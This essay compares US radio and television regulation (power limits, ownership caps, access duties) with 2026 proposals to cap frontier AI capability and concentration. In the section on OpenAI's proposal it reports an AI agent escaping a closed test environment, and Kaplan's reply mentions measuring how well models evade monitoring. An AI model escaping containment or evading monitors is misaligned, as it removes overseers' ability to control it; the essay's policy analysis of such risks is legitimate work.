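If the ground absorbed nothing, a station with ten times the power would deliver the same signal √10, or about 3.2, times as far away, covering ten times the area. Soil absorbs some of the wave, so the real gain along the ground is smaller. More power also enlarges the area in which the station interferes with other signals on its frequency.

Crosley spent $396,287 on the transmitter and put it into daily use in May 1934. Listeners in 13 states and part of Canada could hear WLW satisfactorily, according to *Radio*, a 1938 *Time* report. The signal interfered with CFRB in Toronto, which used a neighboring frequency, until WLW built an antenna that directed its power away from Canada.

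WLW's power also created a commercial problem that no antenna could solve. Its license was experimental, but it sold advertising throughout and raised its rates until only one station in the country, CBS's in New York, charged more. The FCC, which had replaced the Commission in 1934, kept extending the license six months at a time, and by 1938 fifteen other stations had applied for the same power.

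The FCC scheduled hearings for June. Its draft rules capped commercial stations at 50 kilowatts and required applicants for more power to show that they would not damage low-power stations as outlets for local expression. Time noted that the FCC considered 500-kilowatt broadcasting fully proved as engineering. The remaining dispute was over how such stations would affect everyone else.

### The Senate resolution

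In June 1938, before the FCC had given its answer, the Senate adopted a resolution by Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat, declaring that power above 50 kilowatts was definitely against the public interest. The reasons given were that such stations would tend to concentrate political, social and economic power and influence "in the hands of a very small group", and that they would take revenue from weaker stations, which local churches, schools and civic groups relied on.

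The resolution had no legal force, but the FCC depended on Congress for its budget. In March 1939 WLW went back to 50 kilowatts, except for tests after midnight. The FCC has kept that limit for AM stations ever since, even though the House of Representatives passed a resolution in 1962 in favor of allowing more power.

Farm families had the strongest objection. Many lived too far from any city to receive a local station after dark and depended on distant clear-channel stations, whose signals faded in and out. As late as 1961, more than half of the country's land area, home to about 25 million people, had no dependable ground-wave service at night. Higher power would have helped some of these listeners. The FCC instead put a second station on about half of the remaining clear channels, which gave some regions a new station but made the original one harder to hear far away.

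Rival stations also had money at stake. The large ones told the FCC that superpower was too valuable to give to one competitor, and asked for it too. The small ones could not have afforded a superpower transmitter even with a license. They wanted no station to have superpower because, Time reports, they feared losing business to 500-kilowatt stations in their territory. CBS withdrew the one superpower application it had inherited.

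A simple example shows why the large stations and the small ones asked for different things. Suppose ten large stations have 50 kilowatts each, and count each one's share of their combined power:

- With equal power, each has 10 percent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000.
- If one station goes to 500 kilowatts, it has 500/950, or 53 percent, and the index rises to about 3,020.
- If all ten go to 500 kilowatts, the index returns to 1,000.

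Equal superpower would have satisfied the ten stations, but a 100-watt station in their territory would then have faced transmitters 5,000 times as strong as its own, up from 500 times. The limit protected small stations as well as WLW's big competitors.

It is harder to say how much control the limit dispersed. If WLW and the fifteen applicants had all broadcast at 500 kilowatts, 16 of the 728 U.S. stations could probably have covered most of the country between them. The limit prevented that, but NBC and CBS could still reach the whole country by signing up many 50-kilowatt stations. The limit made national reach depend on contracts with local licensees, and the FCC could regulate those contracts, as it did in 1941.

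### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits for their models and promise not to exceed them until they understand the models' behavior better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for good answers and successful work.

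To calculate perplexity, take text the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each next piece. Suppose a model gave the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In powers of two these are 2⁻¹, 2⁻² and 2⁻³, so the average loss is

(1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2

and the perplexity is 2², or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

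Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, by OpenAI's own published figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, the logarithm of perplexity, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but no developer would pass one without showing adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where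 the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman and Brockman argue that shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They say that OpenAI temporarily suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped a closed test environment, and that the company lost ground to competitors as a result.

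### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

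| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

Kaplan's second objection, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), is that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed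 ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts perplexity as a useful measure but agrees that it misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have caught the models that reason through problems step by step. The curve has dropped steeply since GPT-5.3, so perplexity might capture more of the progress in the next few years than it did in the last few.

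Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. The measures could support Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

### Why kilowatts were easier

An inspector could read a station's power from meters at the transmitter or check it from a car with a receiver, and a kilowatt was the same in every city. Engineers could also use a station's power to estimate how far its signal would carry and which other stations it would interfere with, so a regulator could calculate a power limit to prevent a given harm.

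AI has no such unit, because each developer calculates loss on its own text and in its own way. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, not their heights. An outsider therefore cannot tell which company would reach a common limit first. A shared set of secret test passages might fix this if the developers let someone else run the test, but it would not establish which loss is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

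Testing finished models measures their abilities more directly, but the evaluation group METR has trouble keeping up with them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests can also miss abilities that a model has but did not use during the test.

The amount of computing used in training looks like the closest equivalent to kilowatts, because anyone with the records can add it up. Kaplan's post also shows the weakness of this measure. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The *FRONTIER Act*, the main AI bill in Congress, uses that threshold, so on these figures its definition could miss some of the models it was written to cover.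 Better training methods get more capability from the same amount of computing, as a better antenna gets more reach from the same wattage, but training methods have improved much faster.

### Whether a capability limit would spread control

The Senate limited station power partly to keep influence out of a few hands, whereas the developers' proposals aim to keep people in control of AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions concentration but credits competition with preventing it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a September statement of OpenAI's policy, Lehane (2026) wanted safety rules to reduce the concentration of power and to apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier.

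A limit that bound everyone would disperse some power. A leader that had to stop at a fixed level would lose its lead as others reached that level, and open-weight models some months behind could also catch up. In Cotra's scenario, ability doubles every month and the leader is three months ahead. A limit that held for three months would erase that lead.

The difficulty begins when the limit loosens. Under OpenAI's plan a company may go on once it shows adequate safeguards, so the lead then depends on how quickly each company gets approval. If one passes two months before its nearest rival and ability still doubles every month, it moves ahead by

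2² = 4

Large companies can afford more safety researchers and would help write the tests. Whoever judged the evidence could decide which company led the field. The same discretion made comparative hearings for television channels worth manipulating, and leading the AI field would be worth more than a channel.

A limit on each model's ability also does not restrict how many copies a company can run. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times the computing power, that company can run about ten times as many copies and is more powerful. If all models were equally capable, companies would compete to run the most copies, which would benefit the owners of the data centers. The networks got around the limit on station power in a similar way, by adding stations.

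Limits that covered only pretraining might also help the leaders. In the newsletter article *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning or spend the time looking for better training methods. The richest companies can do the most of both. By the time the limit moved, a follower might have the same pretraining loss as a leader but a much weaker model.

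A different design would limit the computing power that developers use to improve their models' abilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would leave computing for outside customers unrestricted, partly because access spreads power and information about what the models can do. A company at its limit would then have a reason to sell more of its computing time or use it for safety research. They concede that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would rather restrict some harmless research than let companies evade the limit by relabeling capabilities research.

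Any of these limits would also need to reach developers abroad. John Brinkley, who sold goat-gland operations as a cure for impotence, lost the license for his Kansas radio station in 1930. He built a new station across the border in Mexico, which eventually broadcast to American listeners with as much as 500 kilowatts, the power the Senate had refused to WLW. Mexico closed it in 1941, after a treaty divided the band among the countries of North America. If only American companies accept a limit on their models, Chinese developers could likewise exceed it from abroad. A treaty could stop them from training stronger models, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

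## Limits on how many stations one company may own

Limiting the power of each station does not stop one company from owning hundreds of them, so American regulators also set ownership caps, which limit how many stations one owner may hold or how large a share of the audience it may reach. The FCC added these caps between the 1940s and the 1970s. Since 1996, Congress, the courts and the FCC itself have removed most of them, and the last national cap, on television, is due to end on January 11, 2027.

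### The chain broadcasting rules

In the 1930s, NBC ran two national networks, the Red and the Blue, and both NBC and CBS had contracts that barred their affiliated stations from carrying another network's programs. In 1939, a smaller network, the Mutual Broadcasting System, had exclusive rights to the World Series and offered the games to stations across the country. NBC and CBS enforced their contracts, and according to the Supreme Court, thousands of people could not hear the games.

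The FCC's chain broadcasting rules of 1941 required contracts between networks and their affiliated stations to leave the stations free to carry other networks' programs and to reject their own network's. The rules also limited these contracts, which had commonly run for five years, to two. A network could not own two stations that covered much the same area. Another rule, aimed at NBC alone, denied licenses to the affiliates of any company that ran more than one network.

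NBC and CBS sued, and in 1943 the Supreme Court ruled against them, five to two. It held that the FCC could weigh competition as part of the public interest without first proving that anyone had broken the antitrust laws. The FCC had suspended its rule against one company running two networks to spare NBC a hurried sale, but NBC's parent, RCA, expected to have to sell one eventually. In 1943 RCA sold the Blue Network for $8 million to Edward Noble, whose company became ABC.

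ABC is probably the most durable result of any ownership rule. It became one of the three national television networks, and nobody had to supervise it after the sale. The contract rules changed less. Affiliates could now turn down network programs, but most kept carrying them because they were popular and cost the station little.

### Seven stations, and the newspaper ban

The FCC also capped the number of stations a company could own. The limit in 1953 was seven AM, seven FM and five television stations. In 1954 the FCC raised the television limit to seven, of which no more than five could be VHF. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could turn down an application that would put a company over the limit without holding a full hearing.

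A cap on the number of stations is easy to enforce, but it counts a station in New York the same as one in rural Montana. Seven stations in the seven largest television markets would reach about a quarter of American households, while seven in the smallest markets would reach well under 1 percent. The networks bought stations in the largest cities and reached everyone else through affiliates, which did not count toward the cap. In 1985 the FCC raised the limit to twelve each of AM, FM and television stations. It also added a cap, initially 25 percent, on audience reach, which is the share of the country's television households in markets where an owner has a station.

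In 1975 the FCC barred anyone from acquiring both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. It let most existing combinations stay and ordered sales in only 16 places, where one owner had something close to a local monopoly. The evidence that such combinations did harm was inconclusive, but in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the ban, deferring to the FCC's judgment. The FCC could also waive the ban, and in 1993 it let Rupert Murdoch buy back the *New York Post* even though his company owned a television station in the city.

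The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018) repealed the newspaper ban, along with a similar rule on owning radio and television stations together. It also dropped a rule that let one company own two television stations in a market only if at least eight independently owned stations remained. Advocacy groups led by the Prometheus Radio Project, which supports community radio, had been challenging such changes in the federal appeals court in Philadelphia since 2003, and that court blocked the repeal. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It deferred to the FCC, as it had when it upheld the newspaper ban in 1978, and held that the agency had made a reasonable prediction from thin evidence and did not have to commission its own studies.

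### Radio after 1996

Radio offers the clearest before-and-after comparison because Congress removed its national cap all at once. Until 1996, no company could own more than 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of that year abolished the cap and raised the local limits, letting one company own up to eight stations in the largest markets.

By the FCC's count, the number of commercial radio stations rose 5 percent between March 1996 and March 2002, from 10,257 to 10,807, while the number of owners fell by a third, from 5,133 to 3,408. Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200, or about one in nine. The national cap had evidently kept companies from buying more stations.

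The loss to listeners is harder to determine. The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied the effect on variety in a 2001 article, using data from more than 200 radio markets in 1993 and 1997. The 1996 Act let one owner hold more stations in large markets than in small ones, so they could compare markets where the law permitted more consolidation with markets where it permitted less. They found that consolidation reduced the number of stations that entered but increased the number of formats (pop, country, news and so on) relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that it increased the total number of formats.

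A small example shows how a merger can do that. Suppose a town has 60,000 people who will listen only to pop and 25,000 who will listen only to country, and two stations with separate owners. If both play pop they get 30,000 listeners each, and neither gains by switching to country, which would bring only 25,000. A single owner of both stations would count the total:

- Two pop stations attract 60,000 listeners.
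- One pop station and one country station attract 85,000.

The single owner therefore adds a country station, and the town hears more kinds of music. Critics objected that formats with different names often played many of the same songs. The larger limitation, for anyone worried about control, is that more formats don't guarantee more viewpoints. One company could run a pop station, a country station and a talk station in the same town and decide what news all three carried.

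### The 39 percent cap and the UHF discount

Congress raised the cap on one company's television reach to 35 percent in 1996. In June 2003 the FCC voted along party lines to raise it to 45 percent, despite opposition in Congress and from groups such as Consumers Union (PBS, 2003). The 2003 rules never took effect (Goldfarb, *FCC Media Ownership Rules*, 2004), and a spending law signed in January 2004 set a compromise cap of 39 percent. Fox and CBS, the largest owners, had already grown past 35 percent, and the new cap was just high enough that neither had to sell stations (Next TV, *New Ownership Cap Fits Fox, CBS Perfectly*).

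The way the FCC measured reach mattered as much as the number. Under a rule called the UHF discount, a UHF station counted for only half the households in its market. The reason, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) explained, was that UHF stations had smaller service areas and fewer viewers than VHF stations. Take a group whose stations are all UHF and sit in markets with 70 percent of the country's households:

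70 × 0.5 = 35 percent

The group is under the cap, with room to buy more. An all-UHF owner could reach 39/0.5, or 78 percent, of households before it broke the rule. If VHF stations covered 20 of the 70 points, the same group would count as

50 × 0.5 + 20 = 45 percent

and would be over the limit.

The UHF discount lost its engineering basis in 2009, when full-power stations switched to digital signals, which UHF channels carry well. The FCC abolished it in 2016, but a new majority restored it in 2017. The FCC's *National Television Multiple Ownership Rule* justified the reversal on the grounds that the discount was tied to the ownership cap and the agency should reconsider the two together. In 2019 Nexstar, a Texas broadcaster, bought most of Tribune Media's stations. The discount let it stay within the 39 percent cap while owning stations in markets with about 70 percent of households.

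Owners also got around the local caps in another way. A company that could not buy a second station in a city would find a friendly buyer for it, then sell the station's advertising, supply its news and sometimes guarantee its debts. Broadcasters call the friendly owner a sidecar. In 2018 Sinclair, another large group, tried to buy Tribune and proposed to sell Tribune's Chicago station at a low price to a business associate of Sinclair's chairman, while continuing to run it. The FCC doubted that the sale was genuine and sent the merger to a hearing, and the deal collapsed. In 2024 the FCC proposed to fine Nexstar $1.2 million for apparently controlling a New York station that a sidecar owned. The caps had been attractive because they could be enforced without an investigation, but these cases required one to establish who really made the decisions.

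### The repeal of August 2026

On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted two to one to abolish the national television cap. It published the official notice on November 12, to take effect sixty days later. In the notice, the FCC (2026) said it would review each large deal individually for its effects on local service, competition and the variety of viewpoints. It compared the change to the end of the national radio limit and called its experience with case-by-case review of radio deals positive. Chairman Brendan Carr pointed out that streaming services and social media face no such cap. The FCC's staff argued that larger station groups could raise more capital and would have more leverage against the national networks.

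Whether the FCC had the power to do this is a separate dispute, and it divides Republicans too. Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, as skeptical that the cap could change without an act of Congress. The arguments come down to a few lines of statute:

- The 2004 law told the FCC to "modify its rules" so that the cap was 39 percent. The FCC reads this as an instruction to make one change, which left its general power to change rules alone. It relies on a 2002 decision of the D.C. Circuit, which treated the earlier 35 percent figure as only a starting point.
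- Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, replied that the 2002 decision came before the 2004 law. That law also took the 39 percent limit out of the FCC's periodic reviews of its ownership rules.
- Ten state and regional cable associations, in the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), argue that Congress had shared control of the cap with the FCC from 1996 and ended that arrangement in 2004.

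Congress wrote the 2004 law to undo the FCC's 45 percent cap, but if the FCC kept its full power over the number, as it claims, it could have gone back to 45 the next day. The law does not expressly forbid the FCC to amend the rule, however, which weakens the challengers' case. Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who voted for repeal, acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and expected the courts to settle the question. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which helps the challengers.

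Opponents challenged the repeal in court in late November. A coalition of unions and nonprofits asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it while the case goes on (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). The coalition includes the Writers Guild, Free Press and the media ministry of the United Church of Christ, the church that challenged WLBT in the 1960s. The American Television Alliance, which represents cable and satellite companies, and the cable association NCTA challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

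The two groups want the cap for different reasons. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a member of the coalition, told The NewsGuild (2026) that an owner who buys stations in city after city can replace local reporting with programs sent from far away. Cable companies worry about fees. They must pay a station for permission to carry its signal, and a group with stations in many cities can threaten to black out all of them at once. In their petition, the cable companies predict higher fees and subscriber bills. Both they and the broadcasters who asked for the repeal have money at stake.

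Representative Doris Matsui objected on the day of the vote that case-by-case review also gives officials something to bargain with. A company has more reason to stay on good terms with the FCC when it needs the agency's approval to buy a station than when it knows in advance from a fixed cap whether the purchase is allowed. More of these decisions may be coming, since the agency has scheduled a vote on radio ownership limits for December 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview*).

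### Nexstar and Tegna

Before the vote, the FCC had already waived the cap once, in March 2026, to approve Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another large station group. The combined company would have stations in markets with about 80 percent of households. Even if all of those stations had been UHF, which count at half toward the cap, the total would have been 40 percent, still over the limit.

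DirecTV and a group of states sued under the antitrust laws, which the FCC cannot waive. A federal court in California ordered Nexstar to stop combining the two companies until trial. On August 6, the day the FCC voted to end the cap, the judge found that Nexstar had violated that order by appointing directors at Tegna (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). In a separate case, the D.C. Circuit had declined in July to block the FCC's approval. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments in Nexstar's appeal of the California order on November 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is scheduled for July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

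Antitrust law has so far held back a deal that the FCC approved, and state officials could enforce it without federal permission. But it is slow, and sixteen months will have passed between the FCC's approval and the trial. It is also narrower than the cap was. An antitrust court mainly considers whether a merger will raise prices or worsen service in some market, and two station groups in different cities don't compete for the same viewers. A company could therefore own one station in every city and give a court little reason to object.

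### What a new owner changes

The best evidence on whether a distant owner changes the news comes from Sinclair's purchase of a smaller group's stations in September 2017. In a 2019 study, the political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain analyzed 2017 transcripts of local news from 743 stations. They compared how the news changed at the stations Sinclair bought from the group, Bonten, with how it changed at other stations in the same markets, which had the same local events to cover and the same audience.

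After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of time they gave to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the usual level, mostly in place of local politics. The slant of their coverage moved to the right by about one standard deviation. Viewership fell slightly, so the stations were evidently not responding to what viewers wanted. National politics is cheaper to cover than a city council because a segment made once at headquarters can run on every station. The study covers one buyer and a few months, and Sinclair's owners are more openly political than most, so other groups may change coverage less. But the same segment could not have run on so many stations if they had belonged to many owners.

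Reach doesn't measure how much people rely on a source. In a 2018 article, *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat proposed a better measure: the fraction of each person's news attention that goes to one company, averaged over everybody. A reach cap would count someone who watches only Fox the same as someone who follows Fox and nine other sources equally, but under Prat's measure the first person gives Fox 100 percent of their attention and the second gives it 10 percent.

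Prat then asked how much harm a company with attention share *a* could do if it were determined to elect the worse candidate and its audience believed everything. Suppose the better candidate would win a share *s* of the vote with honest news. The company takes away the votes of its own audience, leaving (1 − *a*)*s*, and the better candidate loses if that is less than one half. The company can therefore overturn an honest winning margin of up to

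*a* / (1 − *a*)

An owner with 20 percent of attention could shift the margin by 0.2/0.8, or 25 points, so a candidate who deserved to win by 62.5 to 37.5 would tie. Prat meant this as an upper limit, since real audiences are suspicious and real owners care about money. In his figures for the United States, owners of television channels ranked highest and newspapers far lower, because many people watched a channel and followed little else.

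The measure fits AI assistants well, because a person who asks one assistant about everything gives it all of their attention. Unlike a channel, an assistant can also answer each person differently. If one assistant received 30 percent of a country's news attention, the upper limit would be 0.3/0.7, or about 43 points.

AI assistants already choose which news organizations people see. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compiled the owners of 9,761 news sites and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of web traffic for 77 countries. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 1,715, equivalent to about six owners with equal traffic. Grouping sites by owner instead of counting each separately raised the index by a median factor of 1.3. Journalists in countries with more concentrated ownership reported more pressure from owners, though the correlation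 was a modest 0.32.

The study then compared traffic with citations in the answers of five AI systems. Citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five, by a factor of 1.23 for Grok and 2.08 for Gemini for individual sites, and by 1.11 to 1.79 after grouping sites by owner. The study estimated that news concentration would rise by 33 percent if all search traffic in the United States passed through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, and readers followed the citations. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised concentration by 10 percent on the same measure. The FCC's ownership caps did not apply to CNN because it is a cable channel.

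The 33 percent in that comparison describes an extreme case that may never occur, and readers click on only about one AI citation in twenty, so traffic may not follow citations. An answer that cites a handful of sources will always look more concentrated than a whole country's browsing. Most of the citation data came from questions in English, and ownership labels covered 70 percent of the traffic. The ratio between systems is still informative, because all of them have to choose a few sources and some spread their citations much more widely than others, a choice that ownership caps do not regulate.

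### What an AI cap would count

A broadcaster could exceed the ownership cap only by acquiring another license, which required the FCC's consent, so the FCC could enforce the cap by refusing. An AI company can buy chips, build data centers and sign up customers without similar approval. A cap on AI companies would need an approval step, perhaps for chip sales or large cloud contracts, and a definition of what counts as a company's holdings.

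| What the cap counts | Who would look largest | The easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Google and the other cloud companies | Rent chips instead of buying them |
| Chips used | The frontier developers and Google | Spread the work over affiliates and partners |
| Users | Whoever sells the most popular assistant | Supply the model inside other companies' products |
| Investments in developers | Cloud and chip companies with stakes in several | Take revenue shares, loans or purchase commitments instead of stock |

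Suppose a cloud company owns 25 percent of the world's compute, keeps 10 percent for its own models and rents 15 percent to a developer in which it holds a minority stake. Under a cap of 20 percent:

- If the cap counts owners, the cloud company is over the limit at 25 and the developer counts as zero.
- If it counts users, the cloud company has 10 and the developer 15, and nobody is over.
- If it counts the cloud company and its partner together, the pair has 25 and is over.

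Whether a cap on computing power should count use or ownership depends on the risk it is meant to prevent. If the concern is that a developer will run millions of copies of a powerful model, the cap should count use. Ownership matters more if the concern is that an owner will cut off the companies that rent from it.

The FCC faced the same problem with investors and partly solved it. It counts an owner of 5 percent or more of a station's voting stock as having an interest in the station, with a higher threshold for passive investors such as mutual funds. Since 1999 it has also counted an investor with no votes who supplies more than a third of the station's capital, in stock or loans, and either supplies a large part of its programs or owns another outlet in the same market. It reasoned that someone who both finances a business and supplies what it depends on can usually get their way. A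 cloud company that invests in an AI developer and rents it compute is in the same position, so an AI rule could use almost the same test, with computing time in place of programs.

A cap on users would be the worst choice. A company that reached it would have to turn customers away because its product was popular, whereas a television owner at the 39 percent limit could still attract as many viewers as it liked in its own cities. A user cap also would not guarantee a minimum number of competitors. The cap on mobile spectrum did, because two carriers could not hold the same megahertz, but many television owners can reach the same household, and people likewise use several AI assistants. Prat's attention share would be a better measure, though it would require surveys of what people use.

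Whether a company exceeded any percentage cap on compute would also depend on how fast its rivals built. Google, which had about 25 percent at the end of 2025, could go over a 25 percent limit because a rival delayed a data center, then fall back under it when the rival caught up. A regulator could allow companies a year or two to comply, as Congress did in 2004 for television owners who went over 39 percent.

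### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control already exists and needs no new agency or fixed ownership limit. It would stop the simplest route to concentration, one leading developer buying another. It has less effect on companies that grow by building their own systems, as the leaders have. Antitrust law also forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, but it allows a company to win one by having a better model.

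Some AI deals have also avoided the usual form of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the technology of the startup Inflection and hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, but did not buy the company, which continued to exist. British regulators decided that the arrangement still counted as a merger, then cleared it. The arrangement closely resembles a sidecar, because the company had a separate owner on paper while someone else directed its valuable parts.

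Large investments raise the same question. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, consultation rights or limits on the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. After winning its case against Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments. It dropped that request in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of new ones.

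### Separating clouds from developers

A law could go further and forbid one company to own both a large cloud business and a frontier developer. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) include this kind of structural separation among the tools they would borrow from the regulation of networks and utilities. They argue that rules set in advance will work better than antitrust suits brought after the harm is done. They think the industry's structure is already stable enough to regulate, even though its products change quickly, and that waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves.

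Broadcasting tried a separation of this kind. In 1970 the FCC adopted the financial interest and syndication rules, which barred the three television networks from owning a share in programs they bought from outside producers and from reselling those programs to local stations. Independent studios flourished while the rules lasted. The networks argued that cable had ended their dominance, a federal appeals court threw out a revised version of the rules in 1992, and by 1995 the rules were gone. Disney, which owned a studio, agreed to buy ABC that year, and the networks soon came to own most of their new prime-time series.

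In AI, the case for separating cloud companies from model developers rests on conflicts of interest. Google rents compute to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it. When chips are scarce, a cloud company with its own model has a reason to serve itself first. A cloud company that didn't develop models would want every developer as a customer.

The main drawback of separating cloud companies from AI developers is that it might leave fewer strong developers. Google pays for its models from advertising profits and runs them on its own chips, which makes it the frontier developer least likely to fail in a financial squeeze. If its AI business were separate, that business would have to raise billions every quarter, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. Separation also wouldn't limit the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't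 own large clouds. A ban on exclusive deals, and on investments that require the developer to buy the investor's compute, would remove much of the conflict of interest at less risk. If Google were found favoring its own models when it allocates scarce chips, the argument for full separation would be much stronger.

### The antitrust exemption

Antitrust law can also stand in the way of safety. Competitors who agree to limit output usually break the Sherman Act of 1890, whatever their motives, and a pact among developers to hold back stronger models looks much like that kind of agreement. The leading companies have therefore called for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse.

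Broadcasters once faced this problem. Their trade association's code limited how many minutes of commercials a station should show, which most viewers presumably welcomed. In 1979 the Justice Department sued, arguing that less advertising time meant higher prices for advertisers. In 1982 a court held that a related provision, against advertising two products in one short commercial, was illegal, and the association gave up the code. The companies' worry about antitrust law therefore has a real basis, at least for limits on output. Sharing safety research is much less risky under the same law.

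In 1990, Congress gave the television industry a narrow antitrust exemption. It lasted three years and covered only meetings to agree on guidelines about violence. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards in 1992, but these were general, and in 1996 Congress required new television sets to include a chip that let parents block violent programs. The exemption did little damage to competition, but it also accomplished little because the guidelines were voluntary.

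The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970, by contrast, let competing newspapers in the same city set advertising prices together and share profits if one of them was failing, so long as their newsrooms stayed separate. Most of these arrangements have since ended, usually when the weaker paper closed. Owners were able to set prices jointly for years, but most of the cities still ended up with one paper.

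An AI exemption would be safer if it resembled the 1990 law in scope and had some means of enforcement. It could cover only limits on training and deployment for stated safety reasons, expire after a year or two, and leave agreements on prices, customers, wages and chip purchases illegal. Government lawyers and smaller developers could attend the meetings, since a limit negotiated only by the leading companies could be set to suit them, as the 39 percent cap was. A limit set by Congress would need no exemption, because obeying a statute is not conspiring with rivals.

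## Requiring owners to give others access

An ownership cap spreads a medium among more owners, while an access duty leaves the owners in place but bars them from turning customers away. American law has long imposed an access duty on telephone companies and other common carriers, whatever their customers plan to say. The same rule would have required radio stations to sell airtime to anyone who wanted it, so who owned them would have mattered less. Congress considered that rule for radio in 1926 and rejected it.

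### The duty Congress rejected

Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no private person or group should be able to censor broadcasts, and that the government should not censor them either. In *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger of the U.S. Supreme Court recounted the debate that followed. Hoover's two aims conflict because somebody has to choose who speaks. Common carriage was a possible solution, since a carrier serves its customers in turn instead of choosing among them.

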